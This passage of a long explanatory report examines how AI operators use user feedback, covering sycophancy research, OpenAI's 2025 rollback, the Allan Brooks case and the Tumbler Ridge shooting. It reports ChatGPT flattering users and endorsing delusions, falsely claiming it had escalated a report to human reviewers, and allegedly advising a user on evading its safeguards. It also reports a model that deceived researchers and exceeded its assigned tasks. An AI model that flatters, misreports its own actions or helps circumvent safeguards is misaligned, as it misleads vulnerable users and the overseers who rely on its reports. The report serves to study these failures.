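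People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Another 804 people read answers about invented conflicts in which most outside readers had judged the user wrong. The effects on their judgement were larger, and the sycophantic answers again rated 9% higher in quality.

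Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the final version of the research, which covers three experiments with 2,405 people, in *Science*. The experiments measured what people intended to do and did not check whether they later apologised. A 9% difference in ratings is also modest, but a training process that rewards higher ratings applies the same preference to millions of answers.

People's preference for sycophantic chatbots does not seem to depend on thinking the advice is better. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with a third in an even split. Those who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely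 than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. A thumbs-up would not show whether a user felt understood or found the advice useful.

Anthropic looked for the same pattern in real use of Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, define a conversation as having "disempowerment potential" if it could distort a user in any of three ways:

- The user may come to hold false beliefs, as when the AI confirms that a government plot is real.
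- The user may hand over moral judgements, for example by asking the AI whether their partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- The user may hand over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that the AI wrote word for word.

An AI classifier checked 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It found severe potential for false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300, and severe potential of the other two kinds less often. The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down over about a year. Those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

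The share of thumbs-ups fell below average when there were signs that the harm had happened and users had acted on the AI's words or adopted its moral judgements. Many of these users expressed regret, for example at not having trusted their own intuition. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-ups than average. They did not know they had been misled, so they had no reason to complain.

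These results are associations. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more balanced one. People who rate conversations may also differ from other users. Still, the pattern held in every subject area that Sharma and colleagues checked, so the topics people were discussing don't fully explain it.

Operators do not usually train on raw ratings alone, and often use the predictions of a reward model instead. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model, which they call a preference model, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Claude generated 32 answers to each prompt, and the preference model selected the answer it scored highest from larger and larger groups of them. The share of disempowering answers among those selected stayed about level as the groups grew, whereas it would have risen if the model had favoured them.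 Anthropic had trained the model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and it was less biased towards disempowering answers than the thumbs ratings would suggest. It also did little to discourage them, so an operator that wants fewer would need another signal.

### Heavy users and the value of coming back

HH also won because people returned to it daily, and OpenAI already had evidence that frequent use can be a poor measure of benefit. In autumn 2024, its researchers had worked with the MIT Media Lab on a study released the next year as *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The team ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. Most users rarely showed signs of emotional involvement, but a small group showed them in at least half of their conversations.

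The researchers also ran a 28-day trial, which 981 of 2,539 recruits completed. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or whatever they chose. Everyone had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. By the end, participants were on average less lonely but socialised less with other people. Those who spent the most time with ChatGPT socialised less than the other participants and showed more emotional dependence and more problematic use, such as difficulty cutting down.

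The trial does not show that heavy use caused these problems. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the topics, but participants decided how long to talk, and people who were already lonely or dependent may have talked for longer. The trial also had no comparison group without ChatGPT. The association is still a problem for an operator, whatever its cause. Average outcomes can improve while the heaviest users do worse, and a count of daily users does not distinguish a person who gets useful help each morning from one who cannot stop.

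*Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites research in which chatbots' endorsement of users' delusions correlated with longer conversations. An operator that rewards time spent chatting could therefore reward some of the most harmful conversations.

### What OpenAI changed and what it kept

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality issues, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add the sycophancy tests it had lacked and to give more weight to the judgement of testers, whose warning it had overruled. It said it would explain even small updates and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.

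In its first account of the update, OpenAI had also promised to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight. Anthropic's results suggest that this would catch only some of the harm, such as when a user regrets sending a message and can say so a week later. A user who has adopted a false belief may be just as satisfied after a month.

The rollback only partly fixed the problem, because the restored version was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which it described as more balanced. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

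The milder form may have mattered more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was in use for less than a week, so it cannot explain crises that developed over weeks or months. The next section covers Allan Brooks, a user in that period who tried to report what had happened to him. OpenAI and some others say it is unclear how far chatbots cause such crises and how far the people affected would have become ill anyway.

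GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was a more substantial change. It validated users less and challenged delusional ideas more. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI reported that an October update led to 65% fewer answers that did not fully follow its mental health guidelines.

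Platformer described a large backlash when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and cut off access to GPT-4o. People complained that the new model was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Users' complaints had pushed OpenAI towards less flattery in April, and in August they pushed it the other way. When complaints conflict like this, an operator has to decide which ones point to a fault.

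In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. The linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red" and called for "better use of user signals" to top rankings such as LM Arena. Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI had by then adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful. A spokeswoman said the company balanced feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

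Most of this is what Argyris called single-loop learning. OpenAI corrected the weights, the tests and the release process, but kept daily use as a target. This is defensible, since people do return to products that help them, which is the reason OpenAI gives for tracking return visits. But the target creates pressure to approve another version like HH, and the new tests have to withstand it at each release.

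OpenAI has since shown that it will hold back a model because of its behaviour. In September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). In internal testing, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

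This is consistent with OpenAI's promise of May 2025 to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch. However, none of these reports traces the decision to that promise, and OpenAI had other reasons for caution by 2026. The faults also differed, since few customers want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, whereas users rewarded HH's fault. A closer test of the lesson would be whether OpenAI holds back a model that raises daily use when its testers are uneasy about it.

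### The case for learning from release

More broadly, OpenAI concludes from the episode that no set of tests will catch everything and that real use helps the company find problems and learn what matters to users. This is a common argument for releasing AI models gradually. Developers release a model while its faults are still manageable, watch what happens and correct it, instead of waiting for a certainty that tests cannot provide.

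The argument is stronger for rare harms. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial the size of the MIT study, with 981 people, would be expected to include fewer than one such user, while a release to a million people would include about 700. A laboratory study of ordinary size therefore could not show how a model affects these users.

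Critics object that this kind of test puts the public at risk. People who opened ChatGPT on April 25 had not agreed to test a new personality, and OpenAI had not announced the change in advance because it expected it to be subtle. The company's own researchers had set a higher standard for the MIT trial. Phang and colleagues wrote that users should be informed about experiments on emotional well-being and should opt in to them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the New York Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Krueger had seen vulnerable people become attached to chatbots built on OpenAI's technology as early as 2020.

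A defender of gradual release can reply that withholding a model also has drawbacks, since people lose its benefits and its faults remain undiscovered. The remedy for careless public testing would be to start with fewer people, ask for their consent and act quickly when something goes wrong. OpenAI's alpha phase is a step in that direction, and the company acted quickly in April, starting to reverse the update within four days.

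The April case supports the reply more than it supports what OpenAI did. HH went from a small A/B test to all users in two days, which was not gradual. The company could have learned of the problem during the small test, while few users were exposed, but the test measured whether people liked the model and came back. OpenAI did not need to release HH to hundreds of millions of people to discover its sycophancy, because this was a known fault with an existing test, and the company's own staff had noticed something wrong.

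The public was able to show OpenAI that its staff had been right because the flattery was crude enough for people to notice and mock. GG drew no comparable outcry and went back into service. A larger release gives an operator more evidence of less obvious faults only if the operator looks for it, and in the spring of 2025 OpenAI was not yet looking for signs of distress in its users' conversations. Even 700 people in crisis among a million would barely change an average rating, and some of them might give the model a thumbs-up.

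## A user's report of harm that reached no one: Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, spent most of May 2025 believing that he and ChatGPT had made a world-changing discovery in mathematics. When he realised they had not, he tried to warn OpenAI so that it could protect other users. He told the chatbot first and then wrote to the company's support team. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of transcripts, with Brooks's permission, and traced what happened to both reports.

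### Three weeks in May

*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) recounts that Brooks's exchange with ChatGPT began on May 6 with a question about pi. A week earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn its most flattering update and restored a milder version, which Brooks was probably using. ChatGPT praised his idea that numbers might change over time, named it "chronoarithmics" and later claimed that the idea could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. Brooks, who had not finished high school and had no history of mental illness, warned the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others. When almost nobody answered, ChatGPT told him that a security agency was probably watching him.

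Brooks had doubts throughout. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in the lawsuit he later brought against OpenAI, alleges that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT reassured him each time. He also consulted Google's chatbot, Gemini, which at first encouraged him too. On May 24 he described the theory to Gemini more neutrally, as a hypothetical, and it estimated the chance that he was right as "approaching 0%". He then passed messages between the two chatbots for half an hour until ChatGPT conceded.

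Until that day, little in Brooks's behaviour would have looked like a complaint. He had bought a subscription and was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT. He would have counted as a very satisfied customer under a measure based on return visits.

### A report that existed only in the chat

Brooks told ChatGPT that what had happened "needs to be reported to open ai immediately". It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". He was sceptical and pressed it, and ChatGPT said that his distressed language had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also triggered one manually. When he asked about the report's status a few hours later, it said the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

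OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not send a conversation to a human reviewer or see whether other software had flagged one. An automatic flag may still have existed. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, but he told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that he asked the company because ChatGPT's claims to the contrary were convincing enough to make him wonder whether it had added the feature since he left.

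A language model can make such a false claim without any planning, because it produces plausible continuations of a conversation, and "I have reported it" is a plausible answer to a request for a report whether or not a reporting tool exists. But the claim can be worse for the user than a refusal, because someone who believes that staff are already reviewing the case has less reason to contact them. Brooks emailed OpenAI anyway. Adler mentions another distressed user, killed by police in April 2025, who had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

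Chatbots have made similar claims to other users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. One of its labels covers a chatbot implying access, actions or commitments it cannot plausibly have, which includes invented reports but also much else. All 19 users had seen a chatbot misrepresent either its abilities or its sentience. Because the researchers had looked for people who had been harmed, this is weak evidence of how often other users encounter false claims.

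### What the support team answered

Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team to "formally report a deeply troubling experience". He described a severe psychological impact, offered full transcripts and warned that others might come to harm before they broke away. After an exchange with an automated screening system, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it had stored about him.

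Brooks asked whether anyone had read his email and asked OpenAI to escalate it to the Trust & Safety or legal team. OpenAI's next reply was a general note about hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to state false things as fact, and advice to press thumbs-down on a bad response. He wrote again and attached files of excerpts. Adler says OpenAI still did not engage with the details.

The first answer would have suited a complaint about the chatbot's tone. Brooks then told the team that his message was "not about personality changes" but "a serious report of psychological harm". The second answer would have suited a report of a factual error. The advice to use thumbs-down was of little help to Brooks, who was complaining about three weeks of conversation and its effect on his life.

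Brooks eventually got a more fitting reply. Both the complaint and Milton quote a message in which a support agent acknowledged "the gravity of the situation" and called it "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". Milton notes that a person seemed to have written it, though the signature had no surname. So the report may have reached somebody who understood it. Neither account mentions an investigation, or anyone telling Brooks what OpenAI would change. In terms of the seven steps, OpenAI had collected the report and, after several attempts, interpreted it. No public evidence shows that it reached a person who could decide on a remedy.

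### What classifiers could have detected

Adler also tested whether OpenAI could have noticed the problem without any report. He ran classifiers, programs that mark whether a message has a certain trait, on one of Brooks's conversations, which contained more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that OpenAI had developed the classifiers in research with MIT and made them public.

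| Trait | Share of ChatGPT's messages flagged |
|---|---|
| Affirms that the user is unique | 90.9% |
| Agrees unwaveringly | 85.9% |
| Validates the user excessively | 83.2% |
| Is constantly positive | 81.8% |

Adler ran the classifiers months after the conversation ended, so the figures show what OpenAI could have detected in May, not what it did detect. Landymore points out that OpenAI had not said whether it used these classifiers on live conversations. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", but an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI ignored a signal or never ran the software.

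The percentages also come from a single conversation, and Adler notes that the rate varied between conversations. They are hard to interpret without a comparison to ordinary use, since a harmless exchange about a wedding speech might also score high for positivity and validation.

False alarms matter because serious cases are a small share of all use, about 700 in a million users by OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of those 700 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (both rates are invented). It would flag 630 people who need attention and 9,993 who do not:

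630 / (630 + 9,993) = 5.9%

Only about one flag in 17 would be correct. A second check on the flagged conversations could raise that share, but someone would probably still have to read many of them. Moore and colleagues found false flags on a small scale. Their AI classifier marked 81 user messages as expressing suicidal thoughts, and two researchers who read them all confirmed 69. They confirmed 82 of the 133 messages marked as expressing violent thoughts.

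An email like Brooks's is a much better lead than a classifier's flag, because the user has already identified the conversation, explained the harm and offered the evidence.

### What a working route needs

A chatbot first has to be truthful about its ability to file reports. Adler recommends giving it an up-to-date list of the product's features, testing regularly whether it is honest about them, and including this honesty in the principles that govern its behaviour. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report itself, it could have helped by saying that it could not and directing him to a form that works. If the operator later gives the chatbot a reporting tool, the chatbot should confirm a report only after the tool returns a receipt. A reference number that the user can check outside the chat would make a false confirmation easier to spot.

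The report also has to include the transcript. Brooks's transcripts were longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined, and he had to pick out excerpts himself while in distress. A report function inside the conversation could attach the relevant messages, with the user's consent, so that staff could see what ChatGPT said. It could also ask what had happened outside the chat, because the transcript might not show that a person had stopped eating or was about to lose a job.

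Software that sorts user reports by subject also needs to estimate how serious the harm is. OpenAI (2025) described software that sorted millions of support tickets by product area and theme, and gave examples such as a faulty sign-up process and slow image generation. Under such a system, a complaint from a user who finds ChatGPT too chatty could be grouped with one from a user who believes it has chosen him to save the world, because both concern its personality. A message containing a phrase such as "severe psychological impact" should go to a trained person even if its theme is unclear.

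That person needs clear responsibility for the case and enough authority to involve the people who can change the model. Without that authority, even a sympathetic agent can only apologise. Whoever handled Brooks's case would have had to check whether he needed help and find out why ChatGPT had kept reassuring him and then falsely claimed to have made a report. That investigation might have led to a new test for false claims about reporting, which would help users who never write in.

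Brooks had said he was worried about other people, so an apology addressed only part of his message. In a fuller reply, OpenAI would have told him who had examined the transcripts, what they had found and whether it was changing anything. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised reports with independent researchers and public health authorities. They would include borderline cases that did not end in reported harm, because these could reveal early warning signs.

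### The cost of reading serious reports

Adler advises companies to staff their support teams appropriately and to use the safety tools they already have, though he grants that many support staff are not equipped to deal with users in crisis. Reviewing every message would be costly, because OpenAI receives an enormous number of them and few are about serious harm. If those tools can find the serious messages cheaply, specialists do not need to read every question about billing.

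OpenAI (2025) had made a similar point about its own support operation three days before Adler's analysis appeared. Although it handled millions of requests a year, it wrote that support "isn't a volume challenge" but one of engineering and design. Its staff could propose new classifiers and turn individual cases into tests for the AI that answers customers. It is therefore hard to argue that OpenAI was technically unable to sort reports by severity, at least by that autumn.

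The number of staff needed to answer the serious messages depends on how many there are. Suppose OpenAI gets 5 million messages a year and one in 1,000 reports serious harm. Those 5,000 cases take 5,000 hours at an hour each. If the software passes on nine harmless messages for every serious one, and each takes five minutes to dismiss, that adds 3,750 hours. The total is 8,750 hours a year, or about five full-time employees.

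But these numbers are invented, and the true share could be much higher. If 1% of the roughly 560,000 people in OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania wrote in each week, the company would receive about 290,000 serious reports a year and need roughly 170 people to handle them if each report took an hour. That would be a real expense, even for OpenAI. But that many reports would also be strong evidence that the model needed fixing, and fixing it would reduce the number of reports.

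### Reporting and support by late 2026

By July 2026 a user could report a conversation from the message itself by pressing thumbs-down, then choosing "Select an issue" and "Safety or Legal concern", according to an OpenAI help page. This is easier than emailing excerpts. However, the help page and OpenAI's web form, *Report Content*, both present reporting as a way to flag content that may break OpenAI's terms or the law. A user in Brooks's position might not realise that a month of flattery could count. The option also sits behind the thumbs-down, which some of the eBay test users had considered too trivial for a serious problem. The help page does not promise a reply.

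OpenAI has meanwhile handed more of its support to AI. OpenAI (2026) reports that an AI agent now resolves 75% of the issues raised on its English-language phone line without human help, and that an improvement process cut transfers to human staff by 15 percentage points in ten days. The agent follows rules about when a person should take over. Fewer transfers probably mean faster help with billing questions, but a transfer may be the right outcome when a caller reports psychological harm. OpenAI did not say how the agent handles such calls or how many of the avoided transfers involved them.

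Other companies' support chatbots have also given customers false information. Fortune reported in 2025 that Air Canada's chatbot had told customers about a refund policy that did not exist. The payments company Klarna reversed a plan to replace all its human agents after customers complained about its chatbot's false answers. An invented refund policy is similar to an invented safety report because in both cases the customer relies on a procedure the company doesn't have.

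Better evidence exists on how newer models respond to delusions. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took real conversations from 18 users who had experienced delusions and had various models write the next reply at each point. An AI judge then checked the replies for harmful behaviours. The researchers call one group of these behaviours delusional, based on the earlier study's labels for endorsing delusions and misrepresenting sentience or abilities. GPT-4o's replies showed behaviours in this group 50.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, and 64.1% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

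The improvement at OpenAI is large, but Brooks's conversations were far longer than those in the main test, which used at most 20 messages at a time. When the researchers added 100 earlier messages to the start of a conversation, the rate of delusional behaviour rose by about four percentage points. The test also replays old conversations, so it can't show whether a user would have broken away sooner with a better model. And a score for the whole group doesn't show whether a model still claims to have filed reports.

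Brooks found other ways to pass on his evidence. He helped connect the researchers with participants for the earlier study, and at the end of 2025 he left his job to work full-time for the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. His lawsuit became part of a coordinated proceeding in California in February 2026, according to Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. Among other things, he asks the court to make OpenAI submit to regular audits by an independent monitor.

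## A warning seen by staff and not passed on: the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Allan Brooks's report of harm got lost in customer support. In June 2025, the month after his conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's software flagged another user's conversations about gun violence. This time, employees discussed whether to call the police. The company closed her account but did not call them. On February 10, 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a rural town in British Columbia.

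### From the first flag to the lawsuits

OpenAI has confirmed the main events of June 2025, which the Wall Street Journal first reported after the attack. According to Mother Jones (2026), the company's automated review system flagged extensive activity by a user who described scenarios involving gun violence. Some employees debated whether to notify the police. Company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold for doing so, and the company banned the account for misuse.

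The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18 at the time of the attack. She shot her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, and finally herself (The Canadian Press, 2026). More than two dozen others were wounded, according to Canadian authorities cited in CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shootings, an RCMP officer confirmed in AM 920 The Answer's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. The company gave the RCMP information about her use of ChatGPT.

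The ban had not kept her off ChatGPT. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the RCMP announced her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The company had systems to stop banned users from returning, but they did not detect the second account. Under the seven steps, OpenAI had chosen a remedy, but its check that the remedy was working failed.

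In April 2026 Sam Altman wrote to Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Weichel, 2026, *B.C. prepping lawsuit against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy, attorney general says*). David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

By early September, survivors and relatives had brought 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia said in July that it would also sue, and announced on September 21 that it had filed its lawsuit in a federal court in San Francisco. No court had tested the province's allegations, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

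Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT became public slowly. OpenAI refused to give the province the records. Days after the province sued, Mother Jones published what it said were parts of the conversations, without disclosing its sources. According to The Canadian Press' summary of the article, *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), OpenAI closed her first account because she had sought advice about mass killings at a famous real shopping mall, and ChatGPT later advised her on how to get round its own safeguards. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on the article. In December a judge refused to seal the logs as a whole, and documents that the plaintiffs then filed describe her acting out the school attack dozens of times with ChatGPT, according to CBS News.

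### Who made the decision, and by what test

OpenAI acknowledges that it considered telling the police and chose not to. The claim that leaders overruled staff comes from press reports and the lawsuits. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Peak, a Canadian newsletter, several employees urged senior leaders to alert the police, and some read the conversations as showing intent to commit real violence. British Columbia alleges that the review team recommended a referral to the RCMP and that leaders refused. According to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the plaintiffs in another complaint allege two such recommendations, both rejected.

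OpenAI gives a different account in the same article, saying that its reviewers did not identify "credible and imminent planning". If so, the reviewers themselves found that the case fell short of the company's test. Both accounts could be partly true, since a reviewer might think a case failed that test and still want to call the police. Internal messages from June 2025 could settle the question if the lawsuits reach trial.

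At the time, OpenAI referred a user to the police only if the conversations showed "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, quotes this wording from the company's statement after the attack.

The attack came eight months after the flag, so OpenAI may have been right in June that no attack was imminent. Its defence can therefore be accurate even if the threshold was a bad one. There are reasons to require imminence, because predictions about next week are more reliable than predictions about next year, and many people who fantasise about violence never act. But this requirement excludes anyone who plans slowly, however credible the plan.

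In December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the claims. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, says the company denied having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. This is compatible with Altman's apology, since a company can regret not making a call the law did not require. OpenAI had earlier argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, partly because they involve local policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation.

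The company also told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It accused the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively. The refusals suggest that the model often detected what she was asking for, which supports OpenAI's defence against the charge that ChatGPT assisted her. They also left a great deal of evidence about one person in the company's logs. Any refusals on the second account did not lead OpenAI to link that account to the user it had banned.

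According to OpenAI, she received a series of cautious answers and then wrote that she did not like the newer updates. A company that trained on complaints like this without reading them would weaken a safeguard that was working.

### How a flag becomes a ban or a call to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how the company reviews conversations. Software looks for possible violations using tools including classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. When it finds something, a trained reviewer reads the flagged messages and surrounding conversation, and considers any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour.

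If a user types "I'm going to kill my brother", the software may flag the sentence, but a reviewer can dismiss it after seeing that the two have been arguing over a video game. If the reviewer finds that the user has broken the rules, OpenAI bans the user, and the ban should also cover their other accounts. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, a smaller group investigates further, using structured criteria to assess the level of risk. OpenAI notifies the police if that investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

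The reviewers are therefore deciding both whether the user broke OpenAI's rules and whether anybody is in danger. A ban enforces the rules but does little about the danger, because the person can still act without the account and the company may no longer see what they do next. A banned user can appeal, but the people at risk can't appeal a decision not to call the police, because they never learn that anyone considered it.

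All of this depends on reviewers having time to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, an investigation from late 2026, describes "a tiny group" that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and "cannot keep up" with the disturbing content. In its own account of the process, OpenAI does not say how many reviewers it has, how many flags they receive or how long a flag waits for review.

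The lawsuit Raine v. OpenAI concerns an earlier death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for homework in 2024 and came to confide in it, according to PolitiFact. He later died by suicide. His family alleges that OpenAI's monitoring repeatedly flagged his messages but that no meaningful intervention followed, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by their law firm, Edelson. If that is true, the process failed at an earlier stage than it did with Van Rootselaar, whose conversations at least prompted a debate among staff.

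### The case for restraint

Calling the police more often would harm some people who have done nothing wrong. Users tell ChatGPT about their fears, illnesses and worst thoughts, often because they don't want to tell a person. Many may not realise that employees or contractors can read their messages. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that people were reading users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. OpenAI says its safety reviewers have limited access and work under confidentiality rules, but it can't take back information it has given to the police.

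If users believe that a remark about violence could lead to a police visit, some will stop making such remarks, including people who want help resisting violent thoughts and whom the chatbot might have directed to a doctor. Novelists and people who study terrorism also write about violence, and police could question them after a referral.

A police visit can itself do harm. Officers who expect an armed attacker may frighten or injure someone who was only writing a story. An encounter with the police can also be fatal for a person in a mental health crisis. Adler mentions a distressed ChatGPT user who was killed in such an encounter in April 2025, although nothing suggests that OpenAI had referred that user to the police.

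Real attackers are far rarer than users in a mental health crisis, so false alarms are an even bigger problem here than in the search for cases like Brooks's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users in a given week and 100 of them are seriously planning an attack. If software flags 90 of those 100 but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users, it would produce about 100,000 false flags, and only about one flag in 1,100 would point to a real threat.

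A company that passed every flag to the police would report 100,000 harmless people a week, and officers would soon stop taking its referrals seriously. Even reading the flags, at ten minutes each, would take nearly 17,000 hours a week, or more than 400 people working full-time.

### Cases that staff have already judged serious

In June 2025, OpenAI employees were discussing one user, and nobody was proposing to send every flagged case to the police. Each time competent reviewers set harmless cases aside, real threats make up a larger share of those that remain.

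To continue the example, suppose the first reviewers pass on 80% of the real threats and 1% of the false alarms. A more experienced group then studies those cases and recommends calling the police in 75% of the real ones and 5% of the false alarms.

| Stage | Real threats | Harmless users | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by software | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
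| Passed on by a first reviewer | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| Recommended for referral | 54 | 50 | 52% |

By the last stage, about half of the cases are real. The figure of one in 1,100 describes flags that no person has read, so it is not grounds for objecting to a referral at that stage. The filtering has also removed 46 of the 100 real attackers in the table.

Whether 52% or even 6.7% is high enough depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that a threat is real, *a* the harm that a referral prevents on average when it is, and *c* the harm that a referral does to a harmless user, including the loss of privacy. Calling the police does more good than harm if

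*pa* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which means *p* > *c* / (*a* + *c*)

This is the same kind of threshold as the one Cursor built into Tab, with much more at stake. If a justified referral prevents 100 times as much harm as a mistaken one causes, the company should contact the police when the chance that a referral is justified is above about 1%. By that standard, it should not send flags that no one has read, but it could refer a case after the first human reading. Someone who doubts that the police can do much might put the ratio at five to one, which raises the threshold to about 17%. Only the cases in the last row would then qualify.

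The police may be able to do a good deal short of an arrest. An operator sees what a user typed, while officers may also know whether there are weapons in the house or whether a school has raised concerns, and can judge the conversation in that light. But the province's statement that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" remains an allegation. Nobody can be sure what the RCMP would have done with a warning in June 2025, or whether it would have made a difference in February.

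The example assumes that the second reading adds something to the first. But both groups read the same text, and if neither can tell a violent story from a rehearsal, they will make the same mistakes and the share of real threats will rise much less. The public doesn't know how good OpenAI's reviewers are at this, or how many other users staff considered referring in the same period. Failing to call about this user looks very hard to defend if there were three others, but more understandable if there were 3,000 with conversations just as alarming and almost all of them harmed nobody. Edelson, which has also been looking into the shooting, says it has asked OpenAI how many similar situations the company knew about.

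### What OpenAI changed in 2026

On February 26, sixteen days after the attack, OpenAI said it had changed its policy and would have referred Van Rootselaar's messages to the police under the new one, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). By that account, OpenAI had enough evidence for a referral in June 2025, but its own policy prevented one. Changing the policy, rather than just correcting one decision, comes close to what Argyris called double-loop learning.

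In April OpenAI still used the phrase "imminent and credible" but described its criteria as flexible. It can now consider a risk real even if the user hasn't stated the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also announced a "trusted contact" feature, which lets adults name someone for the company to notify if they seem to need support. This gives OpenAI an option between banning a user and calling the police, though a person planning an attack has little reason to sign up.

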